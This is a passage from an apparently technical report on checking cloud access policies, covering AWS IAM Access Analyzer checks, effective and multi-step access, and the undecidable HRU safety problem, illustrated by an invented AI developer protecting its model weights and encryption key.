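According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted*, if the customer lists only resources, as here, the check covers every action on them. If the customer lists only actions, it covers those actions on any resource. If both lists are present, the check fails if the policy might allow any listed action on any listed resource. Each call accepts only one such pair of lists, so some restrictions need separate calls. Suppose Trainer must not fetch weight files or delete configuration files, but needs to fetch configuration files. A single call listing both actions and both groups of files would fail because of the legitimate access, so the company would have to make two calls. The lists also can't include conditions, so they can't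 express "no fetching from outside the private network".

CheckNoPublicAccess looks for access by strangers. AWS's example is a message queue with a policy that accidentally admits the public:

```
aws accessanalyzer check-no-public-access
    --policy-document file://queue.json
    --resource-type AWS::SQS::Queue
```

The result is FAIL, with a reason that names the offending statement, `SqsResourcePolicy`. According to AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess*, the check supports 26 resource types, including buckets and encryption keys, and returns an error for any other type. The check is of little use against insiders, because a bucket policy that named every role in the company would let all the staff read the weights without making the bucket public.

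Customers can also run the check for new access while editing a policy in AWS's web console. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the check is optional and AWS charges for each use. Ben could therefore save his edit without running it.

### Comparing each version with the last

Suppose the AI developer did require every new version of a policy to pass a comparison with the version before it. Call the versions P0, P1, P2 and so on. Each pass proves that one version implies its predecessor, and the proofs form a chain:

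```
Pn  ⇒  …  ⇒  P2  ⇒  P1  ⇒  P0
```

Implication is transitive, so P0 allowed every request that Pn allows. If P0 allowed no forbidden request, neither does Pn. This holds whichever requests are forbidden, so it covers every safety invariant, including those that nobody has written down. This is useful because written rules can themselves be wrong, as Eiers and colleagues point out. However, the guarantee depends on P0. If P0 already let Trainer decrypt the weights, every later version could allow that too and still pass.

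The price is that no policy can ever grant anything new. Trainer needed access to the dataset's key, D, and any edit that provided it would fail:

| Statement added to Trainer's policy | CheckNoNewAccess against the old version | CheckAccessNotGranted for decrypting with K |
|---|---|---|
| Allow Decrypt on `key/*` | FAIL | FAIL |
| Allow Decrypt on `key/D` | FAIL | PASS |

The comparison with the old version can't distinguish Ben's mistake from the correct edit. It would also make accidental removals permanent. If somebody deleted Server's permission to use K, restoring it would count as new access.

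The company would therefore have to approve exceptions, and after each one it can rely only on invariants that somebody has checked against the new version. Reviewers who see the check fail on most legitimate edits may also start approving exceptions out of habit.

One way to make exceptions safer is to check the change itself, as Margrave's users could. If Ben declares that he means to grant access to D and nothing else, the solver can test:

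```
N  ∧  ¬O  ∧  ¬(a = "Decrypt" ∧ r = "key/D")
```

With `key/D` in the policy, this formula is unsatisfiable and the edit passes. With `key/*`, the solver finds a request to decrypt with K. This check would catch a careless mistake by Ben, but if he were dishonest, he could declare that he means to grant access to K.

### Comparing each version with a reference policy

The company can instead compare every version with a reference policy, a fixed policy that marks the most access any checked policy may grant. CheckNoNewAccess supports this directly: the customer supplies the reference policy in place of the existing one. AWS says that such policies typically allow a broad range of actions in one statement and deny the dangerous ones in another. A reference policy for Trainer could be:

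```
R0   allow   *         *
R1   deny    Decrypt   key/K
```

This policy allows everything except decrypting with K. A new version N exceeds it only if some request satisfies:

```
N  ∧  ¬R   =   N  ∧  a = "Decrypt"  ∧  r = "key/K"
```

The right-hand side is the test for the invariant "Trainer may never decrypt with K". Such a reference policy is thus a safety invariant written in the policy language, so engineers can use it without learning formal logic. Unlike the lists in CheckAccessNotGranted, it can include conditions. To keep the weights on the private network, the company could add the bucket's old deny statement, W1, to the reference for the bucket policy.

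An AWS demonstration uses a reference policy to control PassRole, the permission to hand a role to a service such as a virtual server. A developer who can pass a powerful role to a server may gain that role's permissions through it. The reference policy denies PassRole for every role in a group called `my-sensitive-roles`. When a developer proposes a policy that allows passing `my-custom-admin-role`, which belongs to that group, the comparison with the reference policy fails. The proposal also fails CheckAccessNotGranted because it allows every database action that begins with `Delete`, including DeleteTable, which is on the company's list of sensitive actions.

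A reference policy sets the same bound for every version of a policy, so a new version can allow more than the previous one if it stays within that bound. Ben could add access to D, and someone could restore a permission that a colleague had deleted by mistake.

The check can catch only access that the reference policy doesn't allow. Suppose the company trains a new model and encrypts its weights under a new key, K2. The reference policy above would let Trainer use K2 until somebody added K2 to R1. A stricter reference could list only the keys that Trainer may use, which would protect K2 from the start, but then Ben would have to get the reference changed before he could add D. The company would also need more than one reference policy, because identity-based policies don't name the principal they apply to, and Server must be able to decrypt with K but Trainer must not. Anybody who can edit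 a reference policy can weaken the check, so these files need at least as much protection as the policies checked against them.

### Neither comparison protects availability

A policy that refuses every request passes both comparisons, as it would pass any check of safety invariants alone. A change that stopped Server from decrypting the weights would also pass, even though it would take the company's product offline.

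Uber reports that an accidental change to the access policy on an important internal service left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders. About 10% of the policy changes Uber's employees make by hand remove a permission, and the company says a mistake in any of these can cause an outage.

The remedy is to run the comparison backwards against a policy M that contains the least access the company needs, such as Server's permission to decrypt with K. If `M ∧ ¬N` is unsatisfiable, the new version still allows everything in M. A customer could do this with CheckNoNewAccess by supplying the edited policy as the "existing" one and M as the "new" one. Together the two comparisons confine each version between a floor and a ceiling:

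```
M  ⇒  N  ⇒  R
```

### Measuring how much access a change adds

Comparing two policies shows whether an edit adds access but not how much. Eiers and colleagues argue that the amount matters, and built a tool called Quacky to calculate it. Quacky uses model counting, which finds how many solutions a formula has up to a chosen string length. It converts the formula into an automaton and counts the accepting paths. An ordinary solver such as Z3 would have to find one solution, exclude it, and search again. On a simple policy that allowed about 130,000 requests, Z3 had counted 3,446 after 20 minutes, while Quacky finished within a second.

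Their main example is a policy for AWS's automated support systems. In December 2021 AWS expanded the policy and accidentally included GetObject, the permission to read stored files. A bot published the change on GitHub, users objected, and AWS removed the permission. Quacky gave these counts for simplified versions of the policy, assuming that resource names have at most 100 characters:

| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
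|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Removing GetObject reduced the count by a fifth. Removing a narrower action, DescribeJob, would have left it at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. Counting can therefore distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones, which a plain comparison can't do.

Even so, the count is a poor measure of danger. The corrected policy still allows over 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original, so an alarm based on size would have flagged the correct change too. GetObject was alarming because it exposed the contents of customers' files, and the formula doesn't account for a file's value. For the AI developer, access to K alone matters more than access to a million other keys. Counts also include resources that don't exist, unless the user supplies a list of existing ones.

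The work on Quacky also showed that plain comparisons can raise false alarms, because many combinations of action and resource are meaningless, such as listing the contents of an encryption key. Eiers and colleagues say that earlier tools, including Zelkova, did not exclude these combinations. One of the 41 forum policies they tested appeared to allow some requests but allowed none once Quacky excluded the meaningless ones. But a solver that accepts any string as an action also covers actions that AWS hasn't introduced yet.

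### Replaying past requests

Other tools test the proposed policy on past requests instead of using logic. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that retrieves up to 90 days of access logs, evaluates each request under the current and proposed policies, and lists the requests whose results differ. The simulation fails with more than 5,000 log entries. The tool can't evaluate policies with conditions, and its list of supported resources does not include encryption keys.

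Uber built a similar simulator. It creates two copies of the company's authorisation engine, one with the current policies and one with the proposed change, and takes about 30 seconds to report the differences. It starts automatically when an edit removes a permission.

Replay suits that purpose well because a program that needs a permission has probably used it recently, so the logs will show that a proposed removal would break something. Replay is much worse at finding excess access, because people seldom try what they know the system will refuse. Trainer had never tried to decrypt with K, so a replay of its past requests would show nothing wrong with Ben's edit.

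Excess access is also the error an organisation is least likely to notice by other means. Shen (2023) observes in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* that a system that grants too much behaves normally, so nobody complains. The bank Capital One discovered the theft of data on more than 100 million people four months after the original misconfiguration. P-DIFF, a tool built by Shen and colleagues, infers policy changes from access logs as they arrive, so it can raise an alarm only after somebody has used the new access. That may be too late if a single download is enough to steal a model.

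### Testing the real system

Testers can also generate requests that nobody has made yet. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) presents ACtests, a method that runs a copy of a web application before and after a change. The copy can read the real data but can't alter it. ACtests takes requests from old logs or builds them by combining every user, file and action on lists that the administrator supplies.

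The researchers compared these two sources of requests on five real systems, after making random changes to the access rules:

| System | Changes made | Found by replaying logs | Found with generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Wikipedia | 930 | 80% | 100% |
| University course site | 303 | 80% | 100% |
| Research centre site | 710 | 15% | 100% |
| Research group site | 178 | 11% | 100% |
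| Company web proxy | 4,861 | 0% | 100% |

Replay did best where the logs were most complete. Wikipedia's logs covered 18 years, while the company's covered 1.4 days. With generated requests, the tests took less than ten minutes on four of the systems and 1.2 hours on Wikipedia. The perfect scores are less surprising because the researchers changed access to existing resources, which the generated requests covered. Such a test can't cover a weight file that the company will create next month, but a proof about `weights/*` can, because it applies to every file name that begins with `weights/`.

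Testing has an advantage over comparing policies because it includes the data. Xiang and colleagues also compared 193 publicly available packages of popular web applications with the official versions and found 168 vulnerabilities in 72 packages. Maintainers confirmed 54 and rejected eight reports as false positives. In one package, the maintainer had added two database files and a rule to block public access to files ending in `.sql`. One of the files ended in `.sql.gz`, so the rule didn't cover it and anybody could download administrators' account details. A solver comparing only the old and new rules would have passed this change, because the new rules were stricter.

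## Effective access when several policies apply together

Each custom policy check evaluates a single policy, but AWS decides whether to allow a request by combining every policy that applies to it. A principal's effective access is what these policies together allow. A check of one policy can miss access that another policy grants or report access that another policy blocks.

Suppose somebody at the AI developer replaces the two statements in the weights bucket's policy with one, moving the network restriction from the deny statement into the allow statement:

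```
V0   allow   Trainer, Server   GetObject   weights/*
             condition: StringEquals, sourceVpc, vpc-lab
```

Taken alone, the old and new bucket policies both allow only fetches by Trainer and Server from the private network, so CheckNoNewAccess would return PASS. But suppose Trainer also has an identity-based policy that lets it fetch anything in the bucket from any network. According to AWS, a principal's permissions within one account are the union of what its identity-based policies and the resource's policy grant. After the edit, Trainer can fetch the weight files over the public internet.

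The old policy prevented this with an explicit deny, W1. The new policy neither allows nor denies the request, so another policy can grant the permission. The solver's proof that the edit grants nothing new holds only for the bucket policy.

A false alarm can arise if the company also has a service control policy that reserves the key for Server:

```
S0   allow   *         *
S1   deny    Decrypt   key/K
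             condition: the principal is not Server
```

Under this policy, Ben's edit to Trainer's permissions is harmless because S1 blocks Trainer from decrypting with K. CheckNoNewAccess would still return FAIL, since it receives only the two versions of Trainer's policy. The new permission has no effect now, but it will take effect if somebody later deletes S1.

The rules for combining policies also vary with the resource. Tutorials Dojo's *How AWS IAM Handles Conflicting IAM Policies* lists two exceptions to the union rule: key policies, and the trust policies that determine who may assume a role. For example, an identity-based policy can grant use of K only because K's key policy permits it.

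### Requests from another account

An AWS account is a container for resources and identities, and one organisation may own many accounts. If a principal in one account requests a resource in another, AWS evaluates the request in both accounts and allows it only if both evaluations succeed. According to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, an identity-based policy in the requester's account must allow the request.

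Barnett and colleagues use such requests to show why nobody can work out effective access by checking each policy separately. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 asks to fetch a file from a bucket called Photo in account 222. They consider three combinations of policies:

| Case | Ace's identity-based policy | Photo's bucket policy | Does Ace's policy allow Ace's request? | Does the bucket policy allow Ace's request? | AWS's decision |
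|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Allows account 111 | No | No | Refuse |
| B | Allows the fetch | None | Yes | No | Refuse |
| C | Allows the fetch | Allows account 111 | Yes | No | Allow |

The fourth and fifth columns show Zelkova's answer for each policy alone. In case C, its answer for the bucket policy is "no" because the policy names `111` and the requesting principal is `111/Ace`. Cases B and C therefore produce the same pair of answers, but AWS refuses one request and allows the other, so no rule for combining the two answers could be right in both cases.

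When the bucket policy allows account 111, it gives access to that account's administrator, who can delegate it to roles in the account. The identity-based policy on Ace does this in case C. This is convenient because the bucket's owner doesn't have to know which roles exist in the other account. A principal can delegate only access that it has, so Ace's policy has no effect in case B.

Delegation can also change who controls access to the weights. Suppose the AI developer moves the weights bucket to a separate account, and the new bucket policy allows the whole research account. Ben edits the identity-based policies in the research account, so he can give any role there access to the bucket. Checking only the bucket policy would not reveal this, because that policy doesn't change.

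If the bucket policy named only Trainer and Server, Ben could not give another role access by editing that role's identity-based policy, because the request would still be denied in the bucket's account. Naming the roles would not prevent this if the bucket and the roles shared an account, because an identity-based policy alone could then grant access. Separate accounts therefore make it easier to limit who can fetch the weights, provided the bucket policy names roles.

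### How IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer works

Barnett and colleagues built a tool called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to calculate effective access. It needs a model of AWS's authorisation engine, the program that decides each request. AWS's access management service handles 1.2 billion calls per second, according to IT Brew (2025), and the engine's programmers wrote its code for speed. Translating that code directly into logic would therefore be impractical, because the resulting formulas would be hard for people to understand and slow for solvers to process. The public documentation, by contrast, is too general to compare with the code.

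The researchers instead designed a small language that describes which policies the engine consults and how it combines the results. Each line of a program in this language corresponds to a line of the engine's code. Zelkova handles the contents of individual policies.

For Ace's request, a simplified version of the engine takes these steps:

1. It refuses the request if Ace's policy explicitly denies it, or if the bucket policy explicitly denies it to Ace or to account 111.
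2. It checks whether Ace's policy allows the request.
3. It checks whether the bucket policy allows the request to Ace.
4. It checks whether the bucket policy would allow the same request to account 111.
5. It allows the request if step 2 succeeded and at least one of steps 3 and 4 did.

In step 4 the engine evaluates the request again with a different principal, and the model represents delegation in the same way. In the program below, PI is Ace's identity-based policy and PR is the bucket's resource-based policy. `EvalCtx` passes one policy to Zelkova, with the principal, action and resource to use:

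```
AllowI          =  the principal is 111/Ace
                   ∧  EvalCtx({111/Ace, a, r}, PI, ALLOW)

AllowR          =  EvalCtx({111/Ace, a, r}, PR, ALLOW)

AllowDelegateR  =  the principal is a role or a user
                   ∧  EvalCtx({111, a, r}, PR, ALLOW)

Result          =  AllowI  ∧  (AllowR ∨ AllowDelegateR)
```

The tool then replaces each `EvalCtx` with Zelkova's formula for that policy. For case C, this gives:

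```
AllowI:          "111/Ace" = "111/Ace"  ∧  a = "GetObject"  ∧  r matches "Photo/*"
AllowR:          "111/Ace" = "111"  ∧  a = "GetObject"
AllowDelegateR:  "111" = "111"  ∧  a = "GetObject"
```

AllowR is false, because `111/Ace` and `111` are different strings, but AllowDelegateR is true for any fetch. The formula for the result therefore simplifies to:

```
a = "GetObject"  ∧  r matches "Photo/*"
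```

In case C, Ace can fetch any file in the bucket, as it should. In case A, there is no identity-based policy, so AllowI becomes false and the formula has no solution. In case B, there is no bucket policy, so AllowR and AllowDelegateR both become false.

All parts of the formula have to describe the same request. If each part had its own variable for the caller's network, for instance, the solver could satisfy one policy with a request from the private network and another with a request from the internet. The tool therefore shares variables between the separate calls to Zelkova. Barnett and colleagues don't publish the details.

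Real requests can involve more policies and longer chains of delegation than Ace's. The full model has rules for six types of principal, including temporary sessions in which somebody has assumed a role. To keep the formulas manageable, the tool evaluates comparisons between constants in advance, reuses Zelkova's formulas for policies already translated, and drops statements that cannot apply to the principal.

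### Evidence that the model matches the engine

A solver can give a wrong answer about effective access if its model of the engine is inaccurate. Barnett and colleagues tested their model by running the same cases through it, the engine itself, and a simple program they wrote from AWS's public documentation.

Each test consisted of a set of policies and a request. Random combinations would mostly have been meaningless, so the researchers covered every combination of policy types and, for each policy, the cases where it allows the request, explicitly denies it, or does neither. The model and the engine agreed on all of the resulting tests, about 1,500 in total.

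The program based on the documentation gave wrong answers in two unusual situations. One involved NotPrincipal, which makes a statement apply to everyone except the principals it lists. The documentation had not fully described how NotPrincipal in a resource-based policy interacts with a permissions boundary. AWS now warns customers not to combine a NotPrincipal deny with users or roles that have a permissions boundary. Anyone who carefully built a policy checker from the earlier documentation could have made the same mistakes.

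Full agreement on 1,500 tests is strong evidence that the model combines policies correctly, because the tests cover the engine's main choices. The tests give much less evidence about how the model handles the contents of each policy, because the researchers trusted Zelkova with that and did not vary the many ways a policy can be written to allow or deny a request. Outsiders also can't repeat the comparison, because the engine's code is secret.

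The analysis is fast enough to run before an edit takes effect. On a million randomly chosen requests to the tool, the median response time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% finished within 349 milliseconds.

The researchers also compared IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer with an earlier method on 3,819 requests from one of Amazon's security tools, which had used its own code to merge several policies into one before calling Zelkova. The two methods gave the same answer every time, but IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, or 1.31 times as long. The security team still switched to it because it had passed the comparison with the engine and could handle more types of policy. The requests involved only identity-based and service control policies, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the tool handles delegation through resource-based policies.

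### Checking organisation-wide policies before they change

Amazon runs IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer as an internal service that handles about two million requests a week. A security tool uses it to find every principal that can access highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. Another service, which sets up resources in customers' accounts, uses it to check beforehand whether a customer's policies would block the setup.

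Another tool checks changes to Amazon's own service control policies before anyone applies them. One edit to such a policy can affect every principal in a large part of an organisation. The tool sends the proposed policies and the affected principals' identity-based policies to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer. It checks that the change doesn't allow access that should never exist or remove a permission that an application needs.

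Let T be the formula for a role's identity-based policy and S the formula for the proposed service control policy. Let F describe the forbidden requests and M the requests that the role must be able to make. Leaving other policy types aside, the change is safe for that role if neither of these formulas has a solution:

```
T  ∧  S  ∧  F          forbidden access
M  ∧  ¬(T ∧ S)         lost access
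```

Suppose the AI developer still has Ben's statement allowing Trainer to decrypt with `key/*`, and only S1 prevents Trainer from using K. An engineer who finds S1 confusing proposes to delete it. The first formula then has a solution, a request from Trainer to decrypt with K, so the check rejects the change. The counterexample shows who would gain access, which comparing the two service control policies alone could not do.

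If the engineer instead removed the exception for Server, no principal could use K. Server's request to decrypt the weights would then satisfy the second formula, and the check would prevent an outage.

Together, the two conditions extend the floor and ceiling from a single policy to a role's effective access. Barnett and colleagues mention only service control policies and identity-based policies when describing this tool. A company that copied it would also have to include resource-based policies, because these can grant access too.

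### What AWS offers its customers

Barnett and colleagues say a next step is to build versions of their analysis for customers. In June 2025 AWS added a similar feature, called internal access findings, to IAM Access Analyzer. A customer selects important resources, and the service lists the users and roles inside the organisation that have access to them. The findings are based on policies already in force, so they can reveal a bad edit only after it takes effect.

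They complement external access findings, an older feature that reports access by outsiders. For both features the customer chooses a "zone of trust", either one account or a whole organisation. An external finding means that someone outside the zone has access to a resource, and an internal finding means that someone inside it does. The two differ considerably in coverage:

| | External access findings | Internal access findings |
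|---|---|---|
| Policies analysed | Mainly resource-based policies | Identity-based and resource-based policies, permissions boundaries, service control policies and resource control policies |
| Resource types | 15, including buckets, roles and encryption keys | 6: two types of bucket, two types of database snapshot, and DynamoDB tables and streams |
| Resources covered | All supported resources in the zone | Those the customer selects |
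| Price | Free | A monthly charge for each resource |

For external findings, the service sends Zelkova increasingly specific queries to determine what kinds of access a policy allows. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the service reports a possible violation in the rare cases where it can't determine whether a statement gives an outsider access. It does not examine the outsider's account, so it can report that account 111 has access but not which roles there can use it. In Barnett and colleagues' case A, the owner of Photo would receive a finding even though Ace cannot fetch anything yet. This is sensible because the administrator of account 111 could give Ace access at any time without involving the owner.

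Internal findings combine all the listed policies, as IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer does, although AWS does not say whether that tool produces the findings. Each finding shows the actions a principal may take, any conditions, and the effect of service and resource control policies. If the zone of trust is a single account, the analysis covers only users and roles in that account, so a company with several accounts would need to choose the whole organisation as its zone of trust. But the feature does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles in total. An organisation with 1,000 accounts would exceed this limit with an average of 71 users and roles per account.

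AWS has added little to the feature since its launch. In July 2025, it made the feature available in GovCloud, its separate regions for US government work (AWS, 2025). *Document history for IAM* records no new resource types for internal findings up to May 2026, and *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* lists the same six types as the table.

In December 2026 AWS announced a system that gives each AI agent its own identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* notes that AWS has not yet explained how these identities relate to existing roles and policies. It is therefore unclear whether an internal finding would name an individual agent or only the role it uses.

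### Who has access to the weights bucket and the key?

Internal findings could list almost everyone inside the AI developer who has access to the weights bucket. They would list Trainer and Server and what each is allowed to do. They should also show the problem with the rewritten bucket policy, because the analysis includes the identity-based policy that lets Trainer access the bucket from the internet.

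However, customers can add only whole buckets, not individual files or folders, according to AWS's *Manage an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer*. The company keeps its training configuration in the same bucket as the weights, so Trainer would appear on the list from the start for a legitimate reason.

The company would get much less help with the key. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists encryption keys only under external access. The service examines a key's policy and its grants, which are a separate way to permit use of a key, and reports outsiders who can use K, but not insiders. Ben's edit let Trainer decrypt with K but did not change Trainer's access to the bucket, so it would not have produced a new external or internal finding.

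The company could make its own list for K by checking each policy separately. It would run CheckAccessNotGranted on every identity-based policy to find the roles allowed to use Decrypt on K, then add any principals that the key policy or a grant names directly. The list might include roles that a boundary or control policy blocks, but it would include every role that these policies and grants allow to decrypt. Ben's edit would add Trainer to the list.

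To find out who can read the weights, the company would then look for principals on both lists. Before Ben's edit, only Server was on both, and afterwards Trainer was too.

A simpler solution would be to move the configuration files to another bucket and remove Trainer's access to the weights. The internal findings for the weights bucket would then list only Server. The company could rely on those findings alone, because nobody can read the weights from the bucket without fetching the encrypted files, whatever keys they can use. Ben's edit would still have been careless, but it would not have exposed the weights.

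Even the list for the bucket has gaps, although AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes external and internal findings together as a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a resource. External findings leave out AWS's own services, and internal findings cover only users and roles. Neither appears to cover the root user of the company's own account, since it is neither an outsider nor an ordinary user or role.

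Finally, the findings list principals rather than people. A finding about Trainer does not show that Ana can act as Trainer. Companies often record elsewhere who can use each role. In August 2026, for example, AWS (2026) introduced account access manager, which administrators use to assign roles to employees and groups. The company would have to combine these assignments with the findings to learn which people can fetch the weights. It would also have to consider access that people can obtain in several steps, because Ana's KeyAdmin role and Ben's PolicyAdmin role appear on neither list, but both can change who is on them.

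## Access gained in several steps

Effective access describes single requests under the current policies, so it leaves out any access that KeyAdmin and PolicyAdmin could create by changing those policies. A principal's reachable access is everything it can obtain through a series of permitted steps, such as taking on another role and then making a request as that role.

### Principals as a graph

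Reachable access is easiest to study as a graph in which each point is a principal. An arrow, or edge, runs from one principal to another if the first may act as the second or change the second's permissions.

Suppose Ben has corrected his statement, so that Trainer can decrypt only with the dataset's key, D. An engineer then needs to investigate a fault in the serving software, and a colleague edits the policies to let Trainer assume the Server role. The company checks the new policies:

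| Check | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can Trainer decrypt with K? | No |
| Can anybody fetch a weight file from outside the private network? | No |
| Can any principal except Server both fetch and decrypt the weights? | No |

Every answer is correct, and every check passes. If Trainer asked to decrypt with K, AWS would refuse. But Trainer can first assume Server and then make the same request as Server, which AWS allows:

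```
Trainer  --may act as-->  Server  --may decrypt with-->  K
```

CheckNoNewAccess would fail the edit, but it also fails harmless grants. The company could add an invariant that Trainer may never assume Server. That invariant would not cover a longer path, in which Trainer assumes a third role that can assume Server.

A path can also combine both kinds of edge. Xu, Guo and colleagues describe three AWS roles in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*. R1 may assume R2, R2 may assume R3, and R3 may attach policies to R1. Anybody who can use R1 can therefore reach R3 and give R1 an administrator's permissions. A search for a path from R1 to an existing administrator would find nothing, because the path leads back to R1.

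### The safety problem

Computer scientists studied the spread of permissions long before cloud computing. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a system by its access matrix. The matrix has a row for each subject (an active party such as a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, for example, or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Part of the matrix for the invented company is:

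| | Server | Weights bucket | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | act as | fetch | |
| Server | | fetch | decrypt |
| KeyAdmin | | | manage |

Commands change the matrix. A command first tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a list of operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. This command represents the step through Server:

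```
command  borrow (x, y, o)
   if    "act as" in (x, y)  and  "decrypt" in (y, o)
   then  enter "decrypt" into (x, o)
```

With Trainer as x, Server as y and K as o, both tests succeed, and the command adds "decrypt" to Trainer's cell for K. Harrison and colleagues give a similar command for reading a file indirectly. It deletes the right immediately after adding it, but they still count this as a leak because in a real system the subject could copy the file while it has the right.

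The safety problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands can enter a given right into a cell that did not contain it. If none can, the system is safe for that right. Most systems are trivially unsafe while their administrators are in the matrix. For example, PolicyAdmin could let Trainer decrypt with K in a single edit. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted subjects before testing for safety, so that the result shows whether the remaining subjects can obtain the right without the administrators' help.

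### Why no program can solve it for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every system. They showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. No program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

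The matrix represents the machine as follows:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- A subject whose cell contains the symbol X has the right X over itself.
- The subject at the machine's current position also has a right named after the machine's current state, such as q.
- The last subject has a right called "end".

Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. Suppose that a machine in state q that reads X must write Y, move left and switch to state p. The command is:

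```
command  move-left (a, b)
   if    a owns b,  and b has the rights q and X over itself
   then  take q and X away from b
         give b the right Y over itself
         give a the right p over itself
```

If the machine moves right past the last subject, another command creates a new subject, so the tape can grow without limit. At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix reproduces the machine's run step by step. The right named after the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A program that solved the safety problem could therefore determine, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, which no program can do.

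The theorem rules out a single method for all systems, but an analyst may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found errors in the 1976 paper, but its main results survived. They also proved that the problem remains undecidable when narrowed to whether one named subject can ever obtain one named right over one named object, as in "Can Trainer ever decrypt with K?"

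### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The difficulty depends on what the commands can do:

| Restriction on the commands | Difficulty of the safety problem |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| No command creates a subject or object | PSPACE-complete |
| Each command performs only one operation | NP-complete |

If commands cannot create subjects or objects, the access matrix has finitely many possible states, so a program could in principle search them all. The safety problem is then as hard as the string problems that Zelkova solves. Safety is also decidable for real computers because their storage is finite, but Harrison and colleagues point out that this does not make it easy to decide.

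NP-complete problems are those where a program can check a proposed solution quickly but nobody knows a way to find one quickly in every case. Here the solution is a sequence of commands that leaks the right. Harrison and colleagues showed that with g rights, s subjects and o objects, the shortest such sequence reaches the leak after at most this many commands:

```
g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1
```

The company has four subjects, which are its roles, and six objects, which are the same roles plus a bucket and a key. With the four rights in the matrix, the limit is 4 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 141 commands. Few real systems meet the restriction, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

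The proof leaves out deletions because commands test only whether rights are present, so deleting a right can never make a later command possible. Tripunitara and Li found an exception. Under the 1976 definition, it counts as a leak when a subject loses a right and regains it, and this kind of leak requires a deletion. Their correction to the proof raised the limit somewhat. The AI developer needs to know whether a subject can gain a right that it lacked at the start, and the exception doesn't arise for that question.

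Other researchers found more useful restrictions. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size. *On the Decidability of the Safety Problem for Access Control Policies* restricts the safety properties instead of the system, and identifies a useful class that a program can always decide.

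### Administrators who assign roles

Large organisations usually attach permissions to roles and let administrators assign users to those roles. A typical rule lets members of an administrative role assign a user to a particular role if the user already has certain roles and lacks others. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues ask whether a given set of untrusted administrators can bring a user into a forbidden role. The 2005 version, *Security Analysis and Administrative Insider Threat Assessment in Role-Based Access Control*, presents this as a way to assess insider threats.

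In one example, a bank's employees may be loan officers or cashiers but not both. Adam manages membership of the first role and Andy the second. Bob is a loan officer, so Andy cannot make him a cashier until Adam removes him from the loan officer role. Neither administrator acting alone can therefore move Bob from one job to the other.

Jha and colleagues proved that this kind of question is PSPACE-complete in general, as did Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*. The question resembles planning problems in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a series of actions that leads to a goal. With 20 roles, a user can have about a million combinations of roles, and a plan may have to pass through many of them. Some restricted versions of the question remain PSPACE-complete, and others are NP-complete. Jha and colleagues found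 two others that a program can solve efficiently, and the role system in Oracle's databases fits one of them.

These results assume that administrators' own roles never change, which lets a program follow only one user at a time. The assumption fails at the invented company, where PolicyAdmin can edit KeyAdmin's permissions. Without it, a program would apparently have to follow every user, since any of them might become an administrator and help another gain access.

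Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, proved that a program checking whether anybody can reach a target role needs to track only k + 1 users, where k is the number of administrative roles. The proof starts with any plan that brings a user into the target role. Another user, or helper, is indispensable only if, at some step, they are the sole member of the administrative role that the step requires. The proof deletes all role changes of dispensable helpers, and every change to an indispensable helper after the last step that needs them. Each remaining helper then corresponds to a different administrative role, so at most k helpers remain, plus the user who reaches the target.

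For a company with 1,000 employees, 20 roles and three administrative roles, this reduces the number of possible states from 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁸⁰. That is still too many to list, so Ferrara and colleagues also remove roles and rules that cannot affect the answer. In their tests on policies with thousands of users, they often had to track only three or four of them.

### A safe answer from an overestimate

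An analyst can compute a set that contains everything reachable and possibly more. If this set does not include access to the weights, no series of steps leads to them, so the analyst doesn't need to know exactly what is reachable.

The simplest overestimate assumes that permissions only accumulate. Nobody ever loses a role, rules that require a user to lack a role have no effect, and a deny statement counts only if no untrusted principal could remove it. To find what Trainer can reach, the analyst starts with a set C that contains only Trainer and applies two rules:

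1. If a principal in C may act as another principal, add that principal to C.
2. If a principal in C may change any principal's permissions, add the second principal to C and assume that it has every permission.

The analyst applies the rules repeatedly until they change nothing. At this fixed point, C is the closure of Trainer. The process must end because the number of principals is finite and neither rule removes anything.

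The method is sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" when its model contains a series of steps that leads to the weights. Any step that a principal in C could take relies on permissions already in the closure, and the rules add whatever the step grants.

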